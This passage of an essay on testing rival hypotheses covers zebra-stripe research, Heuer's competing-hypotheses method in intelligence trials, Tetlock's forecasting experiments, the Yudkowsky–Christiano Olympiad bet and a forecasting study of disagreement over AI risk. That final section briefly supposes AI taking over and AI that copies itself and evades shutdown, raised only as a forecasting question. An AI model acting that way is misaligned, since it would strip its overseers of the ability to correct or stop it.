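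Another of Lloyd's examples supports Mayr at least as much. Ordinary tree frogs and glass frogs are both green, and biologists explained both as camouflage against leaves. But the two produce their color differently, and researchers who asked why found that glass frogs reflect infrared light, as leaves do, while ordinary tree frogs absorb it. Glass frogs also live exactly where pit vipers do, and pit vipers hunt by sensing infrared. Researchers who stopped at the first good adaptive explanation would have missed the infrared part of the answer. Lloyd admits that neither side has a rule for when to stop looking.

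The philosopher William Bausman thinks Lloyd misdescribes adaptationists and condemns them unfairly. Adaptationists can ask what a trait is for and conclude that it has no function, but Lloyd's argument is about what they do in practice. She supports it with cases, mainly explanations of the female orgasm, rather than a count of how often they reach that conclusion.

### Causes that act together

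Mayr cites neither Chamberlin nor Platt, but both names came up in a related dispute among ecologists. Some ecologists used competition to explain which species live together, arguing that each species keeps out its close rivals. Donald Strong and Daniel Simberloff wanted them first to rule out a null model, a calculation of the pattern to expect if competition had no effect. Elner and Vadas (1990), in *Inference in Ecology*, group Strong and Simberloff's appeals with Platt's, and cite Chamberlin when they complain that ecologists cling to "pet" concepts. Dochtermann and Jenkins (2011), in *Developing multiple hypotheses in behavioural ecology*, report general enthusiasm for Chamberlin among ecologists and list studies that compared several hypotheses, including one with eight explanations for adoption among ring-billed gulls.

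Quinn and Dunham (1983), in *On Hypothesis-Testing in Ecology and Evolution*, made the main objection, arguing that ecological causes usually act together rather than exclude one another. The causes of Chamberlin's Great Lakes also acted together, but in ecology this can make a clean experiment misleading. Suppose that plants in a dry field with poor soil weigh 10 grams. Watering alone makes no difference, because they lack nitrogen, and fertilizing alone makes no difference, because they lack water. Doing both brings them to 20 grams. An ecologist who tested one cause at a time and excluded whatever failed would wrongly exclude both.

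Quinn and Dunham's objection is sound, but it applies only to tests that assume evidence for one cause is automatically evidence against another. An ecologist can treat "both are needed" as a separate hypothesis and test the causes in combination.

Ecologists who do without rival hypotheses can go wrong in a different way, as Elner and Vadas found when they reviewed 23 papers and an abstract about sea urchins off Nova Scotia. In the early 1970s the urchins had multiplied and grazed seaweed beds to bare rock. Lobster catches had fallen at about the same time, so researchers proposed that lobsters had kept the urchins in check. Only eight of the papers used experiments, and only one clearly stated a null hypothesis. In one experiment lobsters preferred crabs to urchins, but the researchers suggested that wild lobsters might not always be able to choose crabs.

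The explanation went through four versions. In the first, the rock would stay bare for three or four years until the seaweed recovered. When it stayed bare longer, the researchers described an irreversible decline, which they attributed to fewer predators in the second version and to complicated behavior among predators and urchins in the third. After disease killed the urchins, the researchers described a cycle of 10 to 15 years driven by temperature and disease. Elner and Vadas point out that outside events rather than experiments ended the first and third versions.

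They grant that criticism is easier in hindsight, and that predators may still have helped control the urchins. But after 15 years of work, they saw no reason to reject the hypothesis that predators had no effect. The researchers' explanations were much like forecasts, and each time events contradicted one, they replaced it with another that fitted.

### Five explanations of zebra stripes

People have proposed plausible explanations for zebra stripes since Darwin's time. Biologists eventually grouped most of them under five functions, each of which suggests where striped equids (members of the horse family) should live. *Benefits of zebra stripes* (Caro, Argueta and colleagues, 2019) also summarizes other evidence on each function.

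| Proposed function | Where striped equids should live | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage | In woodland | Lions and hyenas cannot make out the stripes from far away |
| Confusing predators | Among lions and other large predators | Lions kill more zebras than expected |
| Cooling | In hot places | Striped water drums stay no cooler |
| Social recognition | In large groups | Striped equids groom and associate no more than plain ones |
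| Deterring biting flies | Where biting flies are active for much of the year | Fewer flies land on striped surfaces |

Caro, Izzo and colleagues (2014), in *The function of zebra stripes*, tested all five at once. Of the seven living species of wild equid, the three zebras have stripes all over, the African wild ass has them on its legs, and the others are mostly plain. The researchers scored the number and intensity of stripes on each part of the body, for subspecies as well as species, then calculated how far each animal's range overlapped with woodland, predators, heat and flies.

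They also had to control for ancestry, because if the three zebra species inherited their stripes from one striped ancestor, they are closer to one observation than to three. The statistical models therefore accounted for how closely the species are related. This brought shared ancestry, one of the alternatives Gould and Lewontin said biologists neglected, into the analysis, but only as something to correct for.

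Most measures of striping were associated with conditions that suit horseflies, and the number of belly stripes was associated with the range of tsetse flies. The researchers found no consistent support for the other four functions. Tim Caro, who led the study, told the New Statesman (2014) that the results "were a shock to me". His surprise counts slightly in their favor, since he evidently had not designed the study to confirm a favorite hypothesis. Caro's university, UC Davis, announced that the riddle was solved, and he said the debate could move on to how stripes deter flies.

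### Flies or temperature

Other biologists thought that was premature. In a separate study of plains zebras, Brenda Larison and colleagues had found that temperature predicted striping best, particularly the temperature in the coldest part of the year. Caro and Theodore Stankowich wrote in *Concordance on zebra stripes* (2015) that this finding supported the fly hypothesis. Larison, Harrigan and colleagues agreed in *Concordance on zebra stripes is not black and white* (2015) that the two sets of results were largely the same, but disagreed about what they meant.

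Nobody had counted horseflies across Africa and Asia, so Caro's team used a substitute based on how many months in a row the climate suits them. Horseflies like warmth, so both hypotheses predict stripes in warm places. With invented figures, if the observed map had a probability of 50 percent under the fly hypothesis and 40 percent under the cooling hypothesis, the likelihood ratio would be 1.25, or about a third of a bit. The same map could be much stronger evidence against camouflage.

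Neither side's hypothesis accounted for every stripe. Leg stripes also vary with temperature, but it is hard to see how they would cool an animal. Larison's team suggested that the legs might be striped because the same genes affect the legs and the body, or because of flies. In *Concordance on zebra stripes*, Caro and Stankowich suggested the reverse, that the body might be striped because the legs are. Both sides thus suggested that some stripes might be a by-product of others, but each did so to explain stripes that its own hypothesis did not, and neither tested the idea.

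### Horses in striped coats

Watching the flies was a better way to separate the hypotheses. Caro and colleagues did this in 2016 and 2017 at a livery stable in Somerset, England, that kept three zebras as well as horses. In 16 hours of observation, horseflies circled zebras and horses at rates that did not differ significantly, but landed on a zebra about once every four minutes and on a horse about once a minute. Video showed that flies slowed steadily before reaching a horse but failed to slow down as they approached a zebra, and often bumped into it.

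Zebras differ from horses in smell and behavior as well as stripes, so the team put coats on seven horses to isolate the effect of stripes. Each horse wore black, white and striped coats in random order, for 30 minutes per coat, with its head bare. Far fewer flies landed on the striped coat than on the black or white one. The number landing on the bare heads did not differ significantly between coats. The heads served as a control because smell, movement and the number of flies nearby should affect landings on the whole horse.

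One weakness of the experiment was that the people counting flies knew what the team hoped to learn. Another was that the three coats were made from different fabrics, but fabric cannot explain the similar result in *Cows painted with zebra-like striping can avoid biting fly attack* (2019). The experiment also relied on British horseflies, which have never had to cope with zebras, but *Zebras of all stripes repel biting flies at close range* (2022) describes tests with stable flies in Kenya. Hungry flies strongly preferred impala skins to zebra skins. They showed no preference between the zebra species with the widest stripes and the one with the narrowest, so flies do not explain why the widths differ.

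Someone who thought stripes evolved for cooling had no particular reason to expect this result. If she had given it a 15 percent chance beforehand, against 90 percent under the fly hypothesis, the likelihood ratio would be 6, or about 2.6 bits in favor of the fly hypothesis. But by 2019, earlier experiments had already shown that horseflies avoid striped trays, boards and buckets, so she would have expected the coats to work too. For her, the experiment mainly ruled out smell or movement as the explanation for the difference between zebras and horses.

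### What flies do not explain

Zebra stripes deter flies, but that doesn't establish that they evolved to do so. Ireland and Ruxton (2025), in *Zebra stripes*, regard the fly hypothesis as the best supported, but they list several things it explains badly. Horseflies often bite the belly and legs, yet two of the three zebra species have no stripes on the belly. The mane is striped although flies cannot hurt it. Spots and checks deter horseflies just as well as stripes do. Buffalo and wildebeest live among the same flies but have plain coats.

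Caro's team had answered the last point by saying that zebras have thin coats and that horseflies carry diseases fatal to them. Ireland and Ruxton reply that zebras carry most of these infections with little or no illness, and that the diseases mainly kill domestic horses. They also question the maps, because flies need hosts to feed on and may simply be most widespread where those hosts live.

Nobody has settled how stripes affect flies either. *Why don't horseflies land on zebras?* (2023) concedes that not knowing the mechanism can make a proposed function less credible. *Sunlit zebra stripes may confuse the thermal perception of blood vessels* (2022) suggests that the edges of warm black stripes hide the heat of blood vessels. Ireland and Ruxton think this implausible because horseflies don't need to find a vessel. They cut the skin and drink the blood that pools.

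Ireland and Ruxton favor their own hypothesis, that stripes are a signal to other grazing animals, which was not among the five Caro tested. Wildebeest and zebras eat somewhat different grasses and are safer from lions together, so a zebra could benefit from being easy for wildebeest to find. Ireland and Ruxton scored this idea and four others against 18 features of zebras and their stripes, and separately asked whether each had any supporting data.

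| Hypothesis | Features that fit or may fit | Features that fit poorly or not at all | Unknown | Supporting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterring biting flies | 10 | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Cooling | 8 | 7 | 3 | No |
| Camouflage | 7 | 10 | 1 | No |
| Confusing predators | 10 | 3 | 5 | No |
| Signaling to other grazers | 18 | 0 | 0 | No |

One would expect a just-so story to get a perfect score without data. The people who proposed the signaling hypothesis already knew all 18 features, so its good fit is weak evidence that it is true. It may still be true, but Ireland and Ruxton say that nobody has tested it.

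The fly hypothesis was one of five rivals named before Caro's team compared the ranges, so it could have lost. The rivals predicted striped animals in different places, and nobody had devised them to fit the comparison that gave the fly hypothesis its lead. The fly and cooling hypotheses predicted nearly the same map, so researchers needed other evidence to separate them. According to Ireland and Ruxton, a team that made the air currents over horse hides visible saw none of the cooling eddies that stripes were supposed to create. The signaling hypothesis has not yet had a similar test, but it could if someone put striped and plain model zebras on the savanna and recorded which ones the wildebeest joined.

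## Does listing rival hypotheses improve judgment? Trials with intelligence analysts and experts

Chamberlin never compared investigators who used his method with those who didn't. Psychologists have since made a similar comparison with intelligence analysts, who have a standard procedure for testing several hypotheses at once. Analysts who used the procedure were no more accurate than those who didn't. In separate experiments, political experts' forecasts got worse after they imagined several futures in detail.

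### Heuer's matrix

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the procedure and called it analysis of competing hypotheses. In the chapter of that name in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), he complained that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right, check whether the evidence supports it, and look no further if it does. They fail to notice that most of this evidence also fits other answers.

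Heuer's remedy has eight steps. A group of analysts first brainstorms hypotheses and lists the evidence, including things that should have happened if a hypothesis were true but haven't. They draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. They work one row at a time, marking whether the item is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, and they delete items that fit all the hypotheses equally well.

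The analysts then work down the columns and rank the hypotheses by how much evidence is inconsistent with each. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely, and Heuer thought supporting evidence mattered far less. Finally, they recheck the few items that decide the ranking, report on all the hypotheses, and name future observations that would change their minds. Heuer thought that naming these in advance would make them harder to explain away.

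A 2004 US law, passed after the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq, required structured techniques of this kind in intelligence work.

Suppose a country has moved tanks to a neighbor's border, and analysts use the matrix to judge whether it is holding an exercise, bluffing to win concessions, or preparing to invade. Each cell in the upper part of the table gives an invented probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. If the probability is below 0.5, the analysts treat the evidence as inconsistent with the hypothesis and mark the cell with a minus.

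| | Exercise | Bluff | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks have moved to the border | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Nobody announced an exercise | 0.3 (−) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The army has canceled leave | 0.4 (−) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| No field hospitals have appeared | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 (−) |
| *Inconsistencies* | *2* | *0* | *1* |
| *Bayes' rule, from equal starting probabilities* | *22%* | *49%* | *29%* |
| *Bayes' rule, starting from 70, 20 and 10 percent* | *55%* | *35%* | *10%* |

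The tanks are equally probable under every hypothesis, so the analysts can delete the first row without losing anything. If they start by treating the hypotheses as equally probable, counting inconsistencies ranks them in the same order as Bayes' rule. But the count leaves out base rates, or how common each kind of event is. Suppose 70 percent of past build-ups were exercises, 20 percent were bluffs and 10 percent were invasions. An exercise is then the most probable explanation, even though it has the most inconsistencies.

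The count also ignores how strongly each item favors one hypothesis over another. Canceled leave is consistent with both a bluff and an invasion, so it doesn't affect the count, although it is nearly twice as probable before an invasion. A later version of the method has analysts rate each item from −2 to 2, but they still add up only the negative ratings. Two analysts who agree about the evidence can then rank the hypotheses in opposite orders. If five items count mildly against one hypothesis, it scores −5. If three items count more strongly against another, it scores −6 when an analyst rates them highly inconsistent (−2 each), but −3 when the analyst rates them inconsistent (−1 each).

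Heuer anticipated some of this. He called the count a rough ranking, suggested that analysts could put probabilities in the cells, and told them, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." An analyst who followed this advice and started from base rates would come close to using Bayes' rule.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Dhami, Belton and Mandel's *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019) reports a trial with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization, who had been in the job for 14 months on average. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to a half-day of training in Heuer's method and told them to use it on a problem. The others worked on the problem however they liked and received the training afterward.

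The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the population. The analysts knew 12 facts about him, including that he had a job and did not practice a religion, and what percentage of each tribe had each trait. If the traits are independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46 percent chance that he belonged to the Conda, the second-largest tribe, and a 31 percent chance for the Dengo, the largest.

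After the written analysis, the researchers also asked for the probability of each tribe separately.

| Measure | Used Heuer's method | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Considered which evidence discriminated | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how much the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
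| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |

Random guessing would pick the right tribe 25 percent of the time, so neither group did well. The last two rows favor the analysts who worked without the method, but with only 25 people in each group, those differences could be due to chance. The difference in the use of base rates is too large to be due to chance, and it is what one would expect from a method that has no step for considering them.

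The evidence on confirmation bias was mixed, partly because the untrained analysts showed little of it. All of them considered all four tribes, and of the 20 whose use of evidence the researchers could classify, only four relied solely on evidence in favor of a hypothesis. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed Heuer's central rule and ranked the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone. Another 19 weighed evidence on both sides, which is closer to what Bayes' rule requires.

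The trained analysts were much better at recognizing useful evidence. Their ratings of each fact's usefulness correlated 0.68 with its actual value for identifying the tribe, compared with 0.17 for the others. But among the trained analysts, those who rated the facts best were no more accurate about the tribes, while in the other group better ratings went with better accuracy. The method seems to have helped people identify useful evidence but not combine it.

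### Smaller and newer trials

Earlier trials were even smaller. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2008 trial by Paul Lehner and colleagues with 24 participants. Lehner's team found that the method reduced confirmation bias in people without analytic experience but not in experienced analysts, who had shown less bias to begin with. Other trials had no suitable control group.

*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* reports a 2021 trial in which 191 law students considered a suspect who appeared guilty and chose what further evidence to collect. Some had learned Heuer's method, while the rest had only read about cognitive bias. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect, so the method had no bias to correct. Only about a third of the students who had learned the method said they used the matrix.

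Heuer's matrix may work better with a different layout. In a later experiment, 161 staff and students at a British university chose between two hypotheses using evidence already labeled as consistent or inconsistent with each. Most people who saw Heuer's layout, and most who read the same information as prose, relied only on supporting evidence. Most people avoided this mistake when the hypotheses ran down the side and the evidence across the top.

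The same researchers gave similar problems to 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets. About two-thirds weighed evidence on both sides, 19 percent relied only on supporting evidence, and 15 percent followed Heuer's recommendation to rely only on inconsistent evidence. The researchers then changed the credibility of the evidence enough to reverse the correct answer. Almost everyone who weighed both sides changed their answer, but only a third of those who used Heuer's rule did.

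These results suggest that confirmation bias is less common among analysts than Heuer supposed, but the tasks were poorly suited to detecting the kind that worried Chamberlin, an author's fondness for their own theory. Participants in the British trial had no prior stake in whether the prisoner was a Conda. And when the evidence is already labeled, participants cannot misread it to favor a pet hypothesis.

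### Tetlock's scenario experiments

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that "foxes", experts who draw on many ideas, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory. This main result supports Chamberlin, because a hedgehog has a ruling theory. Tetlock also tested what happens when people spend more time imagining alternatives, and the results of those scenario experiments did not support Chamberlin.

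Consultants sell scenario exercises to companies as a cure for overconfidence. Tetlock had political experts do similar exercises about the possible breakup of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. According to Bryan Caplan's summary on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent before the exercises, but afterward the total for Canada averaged 158 percent. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, which made their forecasts less accurate. Foxes who specialized in the country in question were affected most, while hedgehogs avoided the mistake by dismissing the stranger scenarios.

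The loss of accuracy is the weaker of these findings. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made a breakup seem more likely was bound to make the forecasts less accurate. If Quebec had seceded, the same exercise might have improved them. But probabilities that add up to 158 percent are wrong whatever happens, because only one of the outcomes can occur.

Psychologists call the cause the unpacking effect. When people divide a possibility into specific cases and estimate the probability of each, their estimates usually add up to more than the probability they would give the whole. In two experiments, undergraduates estimated either the overall chance of terrorism or the separate chances of attacks by Al Qaeda and by anyone else. The two separate estimates added up, on average, to 2.4 times the overall estimate.

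When people consider a specific scenario, they think of ways it could happen and judge its likelihood partly by how easily they can picture them. They also lose sight of the alternatives. Tetlock wrote that as the plotlines multiply, it becomes "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". But each added detail makes a scenario less likely, because it is another thing that has to come true. If a scenario has three steps, each with a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has only a 34 percent chance, however natural the sequence feels.

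The analysts in the tribe trial made the same error, giving the four tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 100 percent in both groups. When the researchers asked only whether the man belonged to a friendly or a hostile tribe, the two probabilities added up to 98 percent without Heuer's method and 95 percent with it. The method did not prevent the inflation, and Heuer himself had observed that it tends to make the alternatives look more likely. He saw this as a healthy loss of false confidence. That is probably true in part, but a total as high as 177 percent must also include some error.

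### What did help

The simplest remedy is to adjust the probabilities so that they add up to 100 percent. If an analyst gives four hypotheses 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, the total is 120 percent, and dividing each figure by 1.2 gives about 17, 25, 33 and 25. In the tribe trial, adjusting the analysts' answers with a slightly different formula cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Training in Heuer's method had not improved accuracy.

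The adjustment adds no knowledge, though. It also cut the error of randomly generated answers by about the same proportion, from 33 points to 21. Dividing by the total never changes which hypothesis ranks first.

Averaging several people's answers helped more with the ranking. When the researchers averaged the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts, the error fell to 9 points, and averaging the answers of just three analysts gave most of that benefit. Averaging also reduced the error of random answers, but it brought the order of the tribes closer to the correct one only when the answers came from real analysts.

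Short training can also improve judgment, depending on what it covers. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that in four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, less than an hour of training made forecasts 6 to 11 percent more accurate than a control group's. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of more than 100 books and articles, singles out training in base rates and comparison with similar past cases, which Heuer's steps omit. Dhami and colleagues cite a video game that showed players their own confirmation bias and let them practice avoiding it. The effects of one session lasted at least two months.

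### The case for structured techniques

Heuer claimed that the matrix leaves a record of what the analysts considered, so that colleagues who disagree can find the exact item they disagree about. He did not promise correct answers. The trials had people work alone, so they did not test his claim.

Heuer also thought that analysts using his method would miss fewer possibilities. In 1998 US intelligence reported no sign that India was about to test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. Heuer argued that with his method, analysts would have listed the hypothesis that India was hiding its preparations and asked whether they could expect to see any evidence if it were true. That is good advice, but the missing hypothesis was easier to name after the tests.

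Defenders can also object that the tribe problem was nothing like intelligence work, where sources lie and nobody supplies the list of hypotheses. Dhami and colleagues reply that they see no reason a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a hard one. This reply is convincing about how the method combines evidence, but less so about the brainstorming. Brainstorming could not help when the four tribes were given, so listing hypotheses may still be worthwhile even if counting minuses is not.

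At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Learning from the Science of Cognition and Perception for Decision Making* (2018), the psychologist Gary Klein argued that analysts should prepare for unlikely events as well as forecast accurately, and that strict procedures discourage this. He described an analyst who saw that Germany could reunify, but the published report buried the idea in caveats. Klein does not favor eight-step methods, but his argument supports writing scenarios. Barbara Mellers, whose research team took part in the forecasting tournaments, had argued earlier at the workshop that analysts can hardly learn to improve without numerical probabilities to score.

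Forecasters can both write scenarios and estimate probabilities if they keep the two tasks apart. fp21 found little evidence that scenario exercises work, mostly because the field has shown little interest in testing them, and called this "a yellow light, not a red one". The exercises may well prepare people for surprises, but Tetlock's results are a reason not to let participants set probabilities by how convincing the stories feel.

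### Probabilities for vivid futures

Making probabilities total 100 percent only partly corrects the inflation that can come from writing several vivid scenarios. Suppose a forecaster gives one scenario 30 percent, another 20 percent, and a catch-all for everything else 50 percent. After she spends a month writing the two scenarios, they seem 50 and 40 percent likely, while the catch-all still seems 50 percent likely. Dividing each figure by the 140 percent total gives about 36, 29 and 36 percent. The catch-all has lost 14 points although she has learned nothing about the world.

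She would do better to write down all three probabilities before she starts on the stories, and afterward to change them only for evidence she could explain to someone who hasn't read the stories. She could also begin by estimating how likely it is that one of the two written scenarios is right, since the analysts handled two-way questions well. If she says 50 percent, the probabilities of the two scenarios must add up to 50 percent, however much detail she adds to them.

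## Two attempts to settle disputes about AI risk by early predictions

The intelligence analysts in the tribe trial were given their evidence, but people who disagree about the dangers of AI must first find early events that could help settle their dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers who study how to keep advanced AI under human control, tried this in 2021 and agreed on one bet. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to try it over eight weeks, using a scoring rule. The answer to their best question would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about a twentieth.

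### Sudden or gradual progress

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that AI might one day be powerful enough to wipe out humanity, but disagreed about how suddenly it would become that powerful. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress because many companies compete to build useful AI, so a weak version of any important ability should appear and earn money before a strong one does. The world economy would then grow unusually fast for some years before AI could take over. Yudkowsky expected a jump because somebody would find a key technique, or AI would start to improve itself, and the economy would have no time to speed up first.

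Until shortly before that point, the two views predict much the same news. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, described the search for an exception, and Yudkowsky added details in the comments. Yudkowsky had named several events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including $10 trillion spent on training one AI model, programmers earning $10 million a year, and a doubling of the world economy within four years. Christiano also doubted the first two. He was willing to bet on the third, but Yudkowsky could win that bet only once the world was too close to ending for four years of growth to happen first. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, and found no "clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days".

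Yudkowsky predicted the end point but not the path because he thought that advances in AI often depend on a particular trick, and that nobody can say when someone will find the next one or whether a published paper already contains it. He told Christiano that he was rarely more than 75 percent sure of anything about the future that wasn't obvious. The outcome seemed to him easier to predict, just as a spectator can predict that a grandmaster will beat a novice without predicting any of the moves.

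This is reasonable up to a point, but the spectator knows the grandmaster's record, and no AI has a record of taking over the world. If Yudkowsky's view predicts little about the path, events along the way can hardly count for or against it, and it has to rest on the argument alone. Yudkowsky had a similar complaint about Christiano. He suspected that if AI suddenly became good at mathematics, Christiano could say that the earlier systems had been small and a larger one was bound to do better. Christiano would then be like Platt's chemistry professor, who could explain either bond length.

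### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high-school students with six problems worth seven points each. The forecasting site Metaculus gave AI about an 8 percent chance of meeting a well-known challenge to win gold by 2025. Yudkowsky thought this was too low and estimated at least 16 percent. Christiano first guessed under 4 percent, but raised his estimate to 8 after looking at past problems and the scores needed for a medal. He posted the terms in February 2022 and soon after began treating Yudkowsky's estimate as exactly 16 percent.

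An AI counted only if it was built before the contest and could win gold under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano thought silver or bronze much more likely, perhaps 20 percent, and said he would not change his mind if an AI won either. Separately, he gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which under his rules was usually the sixth.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems within the time limits, scoring 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. The terms had left some room for argument. Yudkowsky had once said the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, which would include models built after the contest, and Christiano had to explain the difference to traders on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, who also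 argued about whether a newer model that did well on the 2024 problems would count. Under the market's rules, it was enough for either man to acknowledge success, and according to a commenter on the original post, Christiano did.

Christiano did better with his forecast for the hardest problem. Neither model solved the sixth problem in 2025. Google DeepMind's system reached silver standard in 2024 and solved that year's sixth problem, but it failed on the third. Christiano's rules counted the third problem as the hardest if it was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra, as they were in 2024. Yudkowsky had never given a figure for the hardest problem, so there is no likelihood ratio to calculate.

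### What one bit is worth

Yudkowsky gave a 16 percent probability to an AI winning the gold medal, and Christiano gave 8 percent. An AI did win, so the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favor, or one bit. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now raise Yudkowsky's share from one half to two-thirds. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favor, or about 0.13 bits.

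Yudkowsky and Christiano could therefore expect little evidence from the bet. If 16 percent was the right probability, the average result would be 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits in Yudkowsky's favor. If 8 percent was right, it would be about 0.04 bits in Christiano's favor. If they had instead found a question to which one gave two-thirds and the other one-third, the ratio would again have been 2, but either answer would have provided a full bit, and the average would have been 0.33 bits. Christiano said he would have preferred a question on which his own position was closer to even odds.

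He had also written down how a gold medal would change his other beliefs. It would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 percent to 50. The first change doubles the odds and the second slightly more than doubles them, so each corresponds to about one bit of evidence, which fits the ratio in the bet.

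Even one bit may overstate the evidence for sudden progress. Christiano called the bet a test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Researchers had invested little in AI that proves theorems, so there was hardly a trend to extrapolate, and a jump there is weak evidence about crowded and profitable fields. One commenter, who took Yudkowsky's side but probably for different reasons, believed that most people in deep learning would have given a probability above 16 percent. If a typical believer in gradual progress would also have said 16 percent, the ratio between the two views is 1, and the medal is not evidence for either over the other. When another reader objected to doubling Yudkowsky's weight, Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. By the time the market resolved, someone else in the thread had "lost track of what the actual generating models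 of this disagreement were".

Consciousness researchers have had the same problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from a joint project between supporters of rival theories, explains that researchers looking for tests on which every theory makes a prediction may compromise on a test of something peripheral to the theories.

### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, began with a larger group in a 2022 tournament. Specialists and superforecasters (generalists with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) discussed threats to humanity for four months. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report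 that neither side materially changed the other's views, although the participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

Some readers thought the superforecasters had not spent enough time on the arguments. In April and May 2023 the institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. The institute recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, most of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and others in the effective altruism community. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

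The participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They argued on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, in which each person had to summarize the opponent's position. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to the growing attention that governments and the public were paying to AI risk after the recent release of GPT-4.

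Each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle. Scholars in other fields don't easily change each other's minds either. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of those who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported changing their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

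### How to score a crux

The organizers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the resulting questions and about an hour each on four. For every question, they estimated the probability of a yes and the probability of the catastrophe given a yes. The researchers calculated the probability of the catastrophe given a no.

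They then scored each question's value of information, which is how far its answer would move a person's forecast on average. Suppose someone gives the catastrophe probability p and would change this to q after an answer. The size of the change in bits is:

D = q × log₂(q / p) + (1 − q) × log₂[(1 − q) / (1 − p)]

value of information = P(yes) × D(if yes) + P(no) × D(if no)

In the researchers' example, Alice gives the catastrophe a 20 percent chance. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she would raise her 20 percent to 28 percent, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 15.7 percent. The two changes are worth 0.026 and 0.009 bits, or 0.015 bits on average when weighted by their probabilities. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.72 bits to her, so the question provides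 about 2 percent of the maximum. That was typical of the concerned group's best questions. When the researchers used each participant's own best question, the median was about 5 percent for the concerned group and 10 percent for the skeptics.

The table gives the median answers to some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so a row does not show any one person's answers.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | Risk if yes / if no, concerned | Risk if yes / if no, skeptics |
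|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5 percent or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
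| US economic growth averages 4 percent a year | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| AI solves one of several famous open mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group's question was about the five safety researchers, including Christiano, and the skeptics' question was about superforecasters. These questions are poor signposts because they don't specify what evidence would persuade the researchers or the superforecasters. The median participant in either group would learn nothing from faster US growth, which commentators often treat as an early sign of powerful AI.

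### The best question

A second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much an answer would narrow the gap between two people. The question about copying and shutdown scored highest. The researchers named this question after ARC Evals, an organization now called METR that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. They worked through the calculation for a typical pair, using the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

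| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
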